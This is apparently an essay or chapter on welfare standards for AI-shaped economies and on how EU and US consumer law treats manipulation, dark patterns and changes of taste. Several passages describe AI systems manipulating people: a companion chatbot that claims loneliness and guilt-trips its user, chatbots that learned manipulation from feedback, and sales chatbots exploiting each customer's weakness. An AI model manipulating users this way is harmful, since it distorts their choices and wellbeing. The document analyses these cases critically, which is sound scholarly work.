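People who left Facebook in 2018 valued it less afterward. This finding is harder to dismiss, but it has two possible explanations. They may have learned that they missed Facebook less than they had expected. If so, their earlier valuations were mistaken, and their informed preferences would agree better with their reported moods. Alternatively, a few weeks away may have weakened their taste for Facebook, and then we again have to choose between earlier and later tastes.

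### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

All of these people left while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students what it would be worth to them if other students left too. In 2023, 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users chose between keeping their accounts and being paid various sums to deactivate them for four weeks. A computer set the actual payment at random, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

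| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked all other participants at the university to leave for pay | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, leave. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, reports that the average payment for TikTok rises to $43 when it includes students who don't use the app.

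Their model explains how people can use something they wish did not exist. Let u(1, X) be what TikTok is worth to a student who uses it when a share X of other students do, and u(0, X) the value to her of not using it when they do. Both are measured against a world in which nobody uses it, which counts as zero. TikTok is free, so the averages give

u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55 and u(1, X) = −24.

It follows that u(0, X) = −79. Compared with a world where nobody has TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off with it and would be $79 worse off if she were the only one without it, so she stays. These figures are approximate, because the students' networks extend beyond their universities and some people would not have complied. Among users who would rather the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

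This result undermines the inference that TikTok is good for the students because they use it. It does not count against preferences as a welfare standard, since the students' tastes need not have changed and their willingness to pay for a campus without TikTok is itself a preference. No student can buy such a campus, so other students' use of TikTok is one of the externalities that the first welfare theorem assumes away.

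To test whether the students were only expressing disapproval of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 272 users of navigation apps. These users put a large positive value on the apps' existence. The students also don't seem to have offered to pay only because they thought a mass deactivation of Instagram wouldn't happen. On average, they put the chance of it at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

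The figures may not apply to students in general, since only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. A month without TikTok also differs from a world without it, since some students might enjoy the break because they know it will end.

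Bursztyn and colleagues point out that in such a market, a company can increase demand by making it worse to go without its product. A recommender system that maximizes use could learn to do the same, for example by notifying people about conversations they are missing.

### What people are able to do and be

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge welfare by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, partly because people can learn to be content with very little. Sen distinguishes a person's capabilities from what she does. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

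Goods affect a person's capabilities only through what she can do with them. If x is her goods and f is a way of using them, she achieves f(x). Her capability set contains every f(x) she could achieve, given the goods she can get and the ways she can use them. If two people own the same laptop but only one can read, only that person can use it to study law.

Capabilities are difficult to measure because researchers mostly observe what people do. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. These are averages of what people have achieved or earned, so researchers can learn little from them about any one person's options. Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people what they are able to do, but Grace would answer that she could never be an architect.

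Measuring welfare by capabilities has a major advantage over measuring it by reported satisfaction, because an AI system can't improve someone's capabilities just by making her content with fewer of them. But it can change what she is able to do. An AI tutor might teach her a new skill, while an assistant that writes all her letters might cause her to lose the skill of writing them herself. She may then be able to write a good letter only while the company keeps the service running at a price she can afford.

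Options that never appear on a person's screen are a harder case. Suppose Grace's city offers an evening architecture course that would accept her, but her assistant never mentions it and she has never heard of it. Nothing else prevents her from enrolling. I think we should say she lacks the capability to take the course unless an ordinary search would turn it up, since people can't use an option they don't know about. By this test, whoever controls the search results partly controls what people are able to do.

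Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and wants governments to guarantee everyone a minimum of each. Sen prefers to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion. This is less dictatorial, but AI systems that influence political opinions could then also influence the welfare standard.

Either approach overrules people less than it might seem to, because a person remains free not to use a capability. Dana may spend every evening with her chatbot as long as she could see friends if she wanted to. But on Nussbaum's view, someone who loses the ability to take part in politics is worse off even if she would happily give up her vote for a higher income.

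### Lists of good things

An objective list counts certain things as good for people whether or not they want them. The legal philosopher John Finnis defends one of the best-known lists in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980): life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

Unlike the capability approach, such a list measures welfare by whether people actually have these goods. If Dana could see her friends but never does, her capabilities may be intact, but she is missing out on friendship.

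This standard seems the hardest for AI to corrupt, because changing what Dana wants has no direct effect on how her life scores. But someone has to decide how to measure the items on the list, and AI could influence both the measurements and the choice of what to count. If a statistical office measures friendship by the number of messages people exchange, an AI system could raise the score by prompting them to send more birthday greetings. The office may also start counting chatbots as friends if enough people come to think of them that way.

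Philosophers can argue for a list, and voters can amend it, but aesthetic experience stays on the list that applies to a person even if she is indifferent to music. Applying the list therefore overrides her judgment about her own good more directly than applying the other standards does. This does not by itself justify forcing her to attend concerts, since a government might accept the list and still think that people should run their own lives.

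Finnis also denies that his goods can be measured on a common scale. If an AI tutor improves people's knowledge but leaves them less time for friends, we need a further argument to decide whether they are better off.

### Counting the options

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden defends the opportunity criterion, which is based on a person's options rather than on outcomes. As Thoma explains it, a person is better off whenever she keeps all her previous options and gains at least one more. This holds even if her preferences are inconsistent or change every week.

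Sugden has also proved a counterpart to the first welfare theorem. In a simple exchange economy, competitive markets satisfy a collective version of his criterion even if people's preferences are incoherent. His result avoids the problem we found in the original theorem's proof, which assumed that the ranking people choose by also determines what is good for them.

Sugden's standard leaves most pairs of option sets unranked. If a shop replaces one coat in its window with another, neither the old selection nor the new one contains the other, and Thoma notes that Sugden offers no other way of comparing them. Thoma also thinks Sugden's criticisms of other approaches don't justify such a radical change, since an economist can still use those choices that people make consistently.

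The criterion overrules people's judgment less than any list does, because no official has to decide which options are valuable. But it still overrules people who want fewer options. If someone asks her assistant to block gambling sites because she thinks she is better off without them, the criterion counts the block as a loss.

AI can also add options without improving anyone's life. A shopping service could design a thousand nearly identical coats, and each would count as an improvement by this criterion. Each offer the service made to Carla gave her an extra option and so counts as a benefit, even though her trades left her with less of both goods. Sugden treats people as responsible for their choices even when their preferences change, so he could reply that she was always free to refuse. That seems a good argument against forbidding the trades, but it doesn't seem to establish that the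 service did Carla any good.

Options that people never see are a bigger problem here than they were for capabilities. If every book in Salvi and colleagues' catalog counts as an option, a chatbot that hides most of them does not reduce the reader's options. If only the books on the screen count, each new screen replaces one small set with another, and we can rarely use the criterion to compare the two. We could count every book that a reader would find with reasonable effort, but then someone must decide how much effort is reasonable.

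### Two economies compared

These standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two economies, Calm and Restless, have the same average income, and everyone in both takes advice from an AI assistant.

In Calm, the assistants have learned that users like undemanding advice. Most people want a safe office job and evenings with a companion chatbot, and they have both. Professional training and choirs are open to everybody, but the assistants never mention them, and few people know how to join.

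In Restless, the assistants encourage people to train for a profession and join a choir. The law bans companion chatbots. People want more from life than they do in Calm, and many of them are disappointed.

The table below uses invented figures. It measures preference satisfaction by the share of people who would choose each economy, which avoids comparing utility numbers across different tastes.

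| Standard | Calm | Restless | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences of people in Calm | 90% choose it | 10% choose it | Calm |
| Preferences of people in Restless | 25% choose it | 75% choose it | Restless |
| Average reported satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 7.8 | 6.9 | Calm |
| Capabilities: people who could change career and have a friend to call in a crisis | 30% | 80% | Restless |
| Opportunity, counting every option that exists | Office jobs, training, choirs, companion chatbots | Office jobs, training, choirs | Calm |
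| Opportunity, counting only what the assistants mention | Office jobs, companion chatbots | Office jobs, training, choirs | No ranking |

Three of these measures favor Calm and two favor Restless, but that count is a poor way to compare them. People in Calm both prefer it and are satisfied with it because their assistants have taught them to want little, so their satisfaction adds hardly any independent evidence to their preference. The opportunity criterion favors Calm for a different reason, which is that Restless bans companion chatbots. An objective list that included friendship and knowledge would probably favor Restless, as the capabilities measure does.

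The standards give more similar verdicts on small reforms than on whole economies. Suppose the assistants in Calm start mentioning the training and the choirs. People's capabilities improve, and they know about more options. Those who still prefer their old lives can keep them. Reported satisfaction is the only measure that may fall, as people like Grace learn what they have missed. I would make this change, and most people could support it without agreeing on what welfare is.

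Lifting the ban in Restless is harder to judge. If its assistants then mentioned companion chatbots along with everything else, people there would know of every option that people in Calm know of, and more. But if many of them followed Dana's example, they might have fewer friends to call in a crisis, which would reduce their capabilities.

### Judging the rules instead of the results

Rather than score Calm and Restless in this way, the economist Viktor Vanberg would have economists respect people's actual choices, as long as these are voluntary and informed, and ask whether citizens could agree to the rules under which they choose. He contrasts this with how welfare economists respect individuals, which is to try to work out each person's utility and use it to evaluate outcomes. Changing preferences don't worry him much, because a person can only choose by the preferences she has at the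 time. In Calm, an economist who followed Vanberg would tell people about the training and leave the rest to them.

Dold thinks information is not enough. He cites an experiment by Halpern and colleagues (2013), who asked seriously ill patients to choose between comfort care and treatment to extend their lives. When the form came with comfort care already ticked, 77 percent chose it, compared with 66 percent when neither box was ticked and 43 percent when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the ticks and let them change their choices, but only 2 of 132 did.

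Vanberg could reply that the patients had made an informed choice and that others should respect it. But the tick had moved the share choosing comfort care by 34 percentage points, and learning about it hardly changed the patients' choices. The same may be true of the readers who kept their sponsored books.

Dold therefore asks whether people have the abilities to examine their own preferences. Like Sen, he distinguishes a person's opportunities from her control over how she chooses. More opportunities may even reduce her control. Someone who moves from a small town to a big city with many more jobs may be so overwhelmed that she takes the first job she is offered, and later feels that the choice wasn't really hers. Economists could support schools, media and arts that help people reflect, without deciding what people should want.

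This idea is attractive, but it needs a better measure of autonomy. Dold borrows Sugden's, which is a person's own sense of being the author of her actions. Dana has that sense, and a company could train a chatbot to strengthen it. It would be safer to test what people can do, such as state the best case against their present preferences.

Both views also depend on politics to set good rules, so an AI system that changes voters' preferences could affect which rules they accept. Both are arguments about values more than tested proposals. Halpern's experiment supports Dold's doubts about information, but it didn't test whether practice in reflection would have weakened the effect of the ticks.

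### New proposals for AI economies

Some recent proposals try to build richer standards into AI systems and the institutions around them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it isn't enough for an AI system to do what its operator wants, because the operator may want the wrong thing. It describes how information about what a user cares about is lost at each step as their wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue in the market.

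Edelman and colleagues object to representing people's values as preferences. A preference ranking shows that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or under pressure. Economists can try to correct the ranking by excluding choices made out of ignorance or addiction, but Edelman and colleagues reply that the theory of preferences doesn't define full information or identify which conditions to exclude. Those decisions require a view about what is good for people.

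One proposal, "thick models of value," would record the reasons behind people's choices and distinguish lasting values from other influences. For example, an AI assistant giving a user health advice might learn that she cares about vitality and joy but has no particular wish to live as long as possible. The assistant could then apply those values to a situation she had never mentioned.

This would help with Mia, whose feed treats her compulsive watching as evidence of what she wants. But Edelman and colleagues list tastes, along with fads and addictions, among the signals a good model should separate from values. Leo's love of jazz is a taste, and much of what an economy produces is meant to satisfy such tastes. A music service needs to know whether he likes jazz as well as whether he values beauty.

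AI could also shape the proposal's standard, because the proposal aims partly to identify what most people would recognize as legitimate values, and AI can influence what they recognize. The designers of a model would have to decide which of a person's changes reflect moral learning and which reflect pressure, and could overrule her if she disagreed. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical" and say it has few implementations, so we don't yet know whether people would accept such a model's account of their values.

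Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants they have helped to create. Ruan's theory, meant for an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable intellectual work, defines the value of a product or policy as the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The theory also takes account of who benefits and of environmental limits, and it treats prices and profits as partial evidence of value. The hours people spend on a feed would not establish its value by this standard, since the feed may have created the wish to watch.

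The theory combines capabilities with something like an objective list, which includes health, agency, security, relationships and meaning. Under the theory, gains in one area cannot make up for falling below a critical threshold in another. Suppose an assistant changes Dana's scores for health, security and relationships from (5, 5, 5) to (8, 8, 2). Her average rises from 5 to 6, but if the threshold for relationships is 4, she is not better off overall.

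The verdict then depends on where the threshold is. If it were 2, the same change might count as an improvement. Ruan deliberately leaves formal models and calibration with data for later, and says that people should first settle the choices about values through a legitimate procedure. That order seems right, but until somebody has made those choices, the theory cannot rank Calm and Restless. It also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system, which is as hard to obtain for capabilities as it was for tastes.

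## How the law on manipulation protects consumer choice

Courts cannot wait for economists to agree on a welfare standard. When someone complains that a company tricked her into keeping a subscription, a judge needs some idea of what she really wanted. Most laws on manipulation supply one by comparing the decision she made with the one she would have made without the trick. We can try out that comparison on three practices:

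- Nina wants to end a video subscription that costs €12 a month. The cancel button is four menus deep, behind two special offers and a warning, and she gives up.
- A chatbot recommends a coat to Hugo, and he buys it. Nobody tells him that the maker pays the chatbot's owner a commission.
- For a year, Theo's feed shows him more and more posts about watches, all of them accurate. He had no interest in watches before. Now he spends a tenth of his income on them and is delighted.

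Nina's wishes never changed, Hugo lacked a fact, and Theo acquired a new taste. Broadly, the law protects Nina best and Theo worst, but the reason is not quite that Theo is buying exactly what he now wants.

### The average consumer

The main EU law on selling to consumers is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member states put into effect through their own laws. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it both falls short of the care and honesty people can expect of a trader and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behavior.

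Material distortion means that the trader appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and this causes her to take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. Transactional decisions include whether to buy, pay for or keep a product, and whether to use a right under a contract. Deciding to do nothing also counts, so Nina took a transactional decision when she gave up.

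The directive describes two kinds of unfair practice in more detail. Misleading practices include false statements, true statements presented deceptively, and hiding the commercial purpose of a message. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence to restrict people's freedom of choice. An annex lists other practices that are unfair whatever their effect.

This law protects what the average consumer would choose with the relevant facts and without undue pressure. This preference resembles Harsanyi's informed preferences, except that it belongs to an imaginary person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect." Courts judge for themselves how this person would react and don't need statistics. They can also order a company to stop the practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the company meant any harm.

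Judging a sales practice by its effect on an imaginary average consumer makes the law easier to apply, but the test works poorly when a chatbot treats each customer differently. Suppose 100 customers each have a different weakness, and the chatbot finds the sales pitch that works on each of them. Each pitch would sway only one of the 100. A court that tested the pitches separately on the average consumer would find nothing wrong, even though the chatbot had persuaded all 100 customers to buy.

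A court could treat a trader's search for consumers' weaknesses as a single practice. It can also judge the practice from the perspective of the average member of a group, if the trader was targeting that group or if the group is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. But a single consumer probably doesn't count as a group.

According to the directive's preamble, companies may still use ordinary marketing, such as product placement, branding and incentives, to affect how people see a product, provided people can still make an informed decision. A watchmaker may therefore give Theo a taste for watches by showing them on the wrists of film stars. The directive protects consumers from false beliefs and pressure, but generally not from advertising that changes their tastes.

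### Genuine intentions

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates social networks, online marketplaces and other online platforms. Article 25 forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission says this ban on dark patterns is meant to stop platforms from misleading or coercing users into actions that may not match their "genuine intentions."

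This phrase could cover people's plans as well as their informed choices. Suppose Mia intends to stop watching videos at eleven, but the next one starts automatically and she keeps watching. She knows how autoplay works, so she doesn't lack information, but she hasn't followed her plan. The phrase offers Theo less protection because he intends to buy his watches.

Article 25 also has a large exception for practices covered by the 2005 directive or by data protection law. The directive covers most of what companies do to sell things to consumers, so Nina's complaint would normally fall under it instead.

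### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, when the Commission also published guidelines on the ban. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants courts and regulators to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

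The ban applies only if four conditions hold at once. We can test them on Dana's companion chatbot.

**The AI system must be on the market or in use.** This condition covers both the company that supplies the chatbot and any business that uses it, but not research and testing before release.

For the ban to apply, the system must use at least one of three kinds of forbidden technique. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, such as with images that flash by too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are meant to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. People may notice these techniques and still be unable to resist them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Dana's chatbot may meet this condition both by claiming to be lonely and by making her feel guilty about leaving.

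The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better feedback from people, as the chatbots trained on simulated users did. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

The phrase **"material distortion of behavior"** comes from the 2005 directive. The technique must substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider the average person in the affected group, but the Commission allows them to consider a particular individual when the manipulation is personalized. This would help with the 100 sales pitches.

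Without the chatbot, Dana would probably not have given up her evenings with friends. It is less clear whether her decisions were uninformed. The Commission thinks an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's behavior. Few people who start using a companion chatbot know how it might change them, so many of their decisions could count as uninformed if this requirement is taken literally.

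The law applies only if the distorted behavior causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, whether the victims are especially vulnerable, and whether small harms add up. Harm from outside causes that the company couldn't foresee or control doesn't count.

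Dana's case falls between two of the Commission's examples. In one, a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addictive behavior, which could lead to suicide. In the other, a companion is designed to be appealing and people use it more, but it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. Only the first could violate the ban. Dana has become attached to her chatbot and has lost touch with her friends, but she is happy and physically well, so a regulator might struggle to prove significant harm.

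This last condition adds a welfare standard that doesn't depend entirely on preferences. In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. That reasoning would also apply to someone who had been happy to smoke. Grace's loss of ambition is harder to fit into the Commission's categories, unless she can show that it cost her money or damaged her mental health.

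Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A violation also requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but it does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to protect themselves. One example of a banned system is a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture. The Commission also warns that exploiting children may shape their values and beliefs, so this ban comes closer to protecting tastes.

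However, the Commission says that loneliness is not a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. Cohen (2023) criticized the draft Act for treating vulnerability as a feature of groups, even though AI can discover individuals' weaknesses. That criticism still applies to Article 5(1)(b). A company that exploits Dana's loneliness could break the ban in Article 5(1)(a), but only if the ban's other conditions are met.

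### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. This test is similar to the EU's rules on misleading practices.

A practice is unfair under the law if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. If a hidden cancel button makes a million people pay an extra $10 each, the injury is $10 million. A clear button would cost almost nothing, so hiding it has little benefit to outweigh that injury.

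It is harder to say whether Theo has suffered an injury, because his watches were a waste of money by his earlier tastes but worth buying by his later ones. The FTC has also said since 1980 that emotional and other subjective harms do not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

In its best-known subscription case, the FTC accused Amazon in 2023 of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard for them to leave. The agency said that canceling took four pages and six clicks, with 15 options along the way, and that Amazon employees called the process "Iliad," after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The case relied partly on a law that requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement came during the trial, so the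 jury never reached a verdict.

Some states go further. Under California's privacy law, a person has not consented to the use of her data if a company obtained her agreement through a dark pattern. The state's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be children to take breaks. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that restriction. If Dana believed her chatbot was human, the final law could correct that belief, but it would do little about her growing attachment to the chatbot.

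The First Amendment also limits what American governments can do. They can ban misleading advertising, but they can restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product only if they show that the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to show as protected expression when they reflect the platform's own content standards. The Court left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior, as Theo's might.

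The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the EU directive's ideas of the average consumer and the transactional decision. It also lets the competition regulator decide cases itself and fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. By contrast, the December 2025 draft of the Chinese internet regulator's rules on human-like AI services barred providers from designing a service to replace people's social relationships, control their psychology or make them dependent. A regulator could apply that rule without working out what any user would otherwise have decided.

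### How much dark patterns change decisions

For dark patterns, an experiment can make the comparison the law requires. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered a data protection plan to Americans taking an online survey. The plan would be free at first but later cost money. One group could simply accept or decline. A second faced mild dark patterns, such as an accept button marked as recommended and no equally clear button for refusing. A third faced aggressive ones, including several screens of information they had to sit through and a confusingly worded question.

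| Version | Accepted the plan | Increase over the simple choice | Share of acceptances due to dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice | 11.3% | | |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 14.5 points | 56% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 30.6 points | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that the dark patterns deterred nobody who would otherwise have accepted. On that assumption, more than half of those who accepted in the mild version would have declined if given a simple choice.

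The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one caused little backlash, so mild dark patterns may be more attractive to companies that want to keep their customers' goodwill. People with less education were also more susceptible to the mild patterns. The plan was not real, so the experiment can't show how many people would have canceled before paying.

Dark patterns also seem to be common. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that the European Commission found manipulative marketing on more than 80 percent of popular shopping websites and apps, and estimated that such practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year.

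### Applying the laws to the three practices

| Law | Nina's cancel button | Hugo's coat | Theo's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directive | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if the hidden commission was likely to affect the decision | Lawful, unless posts conceal advertising |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Left to the directive | Left to the directive | Probably lawful without a manipulative interface |
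| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unlikely to apply, since the harm is small and there may be no AI | Unlikely to apply to one coat | Needs a forbidden technique and significant harm |
| FTC Act | Probably unfair | Probably deceptive if the commission matters to buyers | Difficult to prove deception or injury |

Nina's case is the easiest. The directive requires courts to consider disproportionate barriers to ending a contract when deciding whether a practice is aggressive. Her attempt to cancel is good evidence of what she wanted, and the company could test how many more people would finish canceling if the button were easy to find. But the strictest law in the table is unlikely to help her, because losing €12 a month is not significant harm.

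Hugo's case is also fairly clear in principle, because a company breaks the directive if it doesn't disclose the commercial purpose of a recommendation and this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise make. But his case should be compared with one in which the chatbot discloses the commission and still tries to sell him the coat. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels and a warning reduced a persuasive chatbot's influence only slightly, if at all.

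A company could use this result to argue that hiding the commission made little difference. A court might disagree, since it can use its own judgment about the average consumer. But even if Hugo wins, the law may require only a label, which may leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

Hugo is comparing the decisions he would make with and without the disclosure, given the same tastes. Theo's tastes changed over a year with the feed, so he is comparing the decision he made with the one he would have made with his old tastes and the same information. His two decisions also differ, since he would not otherwise have bought the watches.

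So the comparison with what he would otherwise have decided doesn't rule out his complaint. The obstacle is the other half of the test, which requires the company to have impaired his ability to make an informed decision, because he knows what the watches cost and what they do. If legislators kept only the comparison, they would ban nearly all successful advertising, since its purpose is to get people to buy things they would not otherwise have bought.

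The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act may offer a way around this problem, because they include a system's effects on a person's behavior in what that person needs to know. Theo may not know that his feed gave him a taste for watches, but if someone told him today, he might well buy the next watch anyway. The information would have been more useful a year ago, when he could have turned off the recommendations before they changed what he wanted.

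### Rules for the design of a feed

Some laws avoid the comparison by regulating how a service works. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society from their design, including the design of their recommender systems. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may violate the Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. The finding is not final, and it concerns addictive design, a narrower problem than changing people's tastes.

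On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. As of December, the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it before it becomes law. The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* explains that the proposal keeps the directive's main principles but adds specific rules on dark patterns, addictive design and personalization that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

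These rules would help Nina and perhaps Hugo. Companies would have to make subscriptions easier to cancel, and influencers would have to disclose advertising clearly. The proposal also covers AI agents that buy things for people. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances but think parts of the text need clarification. They leave for later analysis whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from AI agents and personalized prices.

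The part most relevant to Theo would let adults turn off features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. This relies on people's preferences about their own preferences. It could help Mia, who wishes she watched less, but Theo is happy with his feed and has no reason to turn these features off.

Some members of the European Parliament want stronger defaults. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, who objects that an off switch puts the responsibility on users when the apps are designed to undermine their choices. Her group wants non-personalized recommendations by default and addictive features off unless a user explicitly agrees to them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also argues that the proposal leaves too much to users.

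The choice of default could matter a great deal, as it did for the seriously ill patients whose forms came with a box already ticked. If few people ever change their feed settings, the default would largely determine what they see.

### Whether the law should reach changes of taste

There are good reasons to leave Theo's feed alone. He is an adult who likes his watches and can afford them. Proving that the feed changed his tastes would require a long experiment of a kind hardly anyone has run, and someone would have to decide what he would have seen without the feed. Even with proof, a regulator who wanted to protect him would have to prefer his earlier tastes to his later ones, or decide for itself how he should spend his money.

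A general ban would also cover influences that people value. Publishers, music teachers and friends all give people new tastes. The Commission tries to separate persuasion from manipulation partly by asking whether both sides benefit or the manipulator gains at the other's expense. But whether Theo benefited depends on whether we judge by his tastes before or after they changed.

The present rules give companies a reason to change tastes instead of beliefs. A company that cannot legally tell Theo the lie that a watch will keep its value may instead spend a year making him want one. As regulators get better at detecting lies and hidden buttons, changing tastes becomes more attractive by comparison. A feed can also adapt to Theo's reactions every day, unlike a novel, which is the same for every reader. He can recognize an advertisement and ignore it, but he may never have occasion to object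 to a gradual change in his feed.

Proof is also difficult partly because the company may have a record of what Theo's feed showed him, while he doesn't. Under the 2005 directive, courts can already require traders to provide evidence for their factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate. Legislators could similarly require large platforms to test how their feeds affect people's tastes over several months and give the results to independent researchers.

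The objections are strong against banning changes of taste but weaker against rules of this kind. A law could make personalized recommendations optional, give users a record of what their feed has promoted, and let them reset the feed. These measures would cost companies money, and some people would find an unpersonalized feed dull. But no official would have to decide whether Theo should like watches, and he could turn off the recommendations for a month to see whether he still did.
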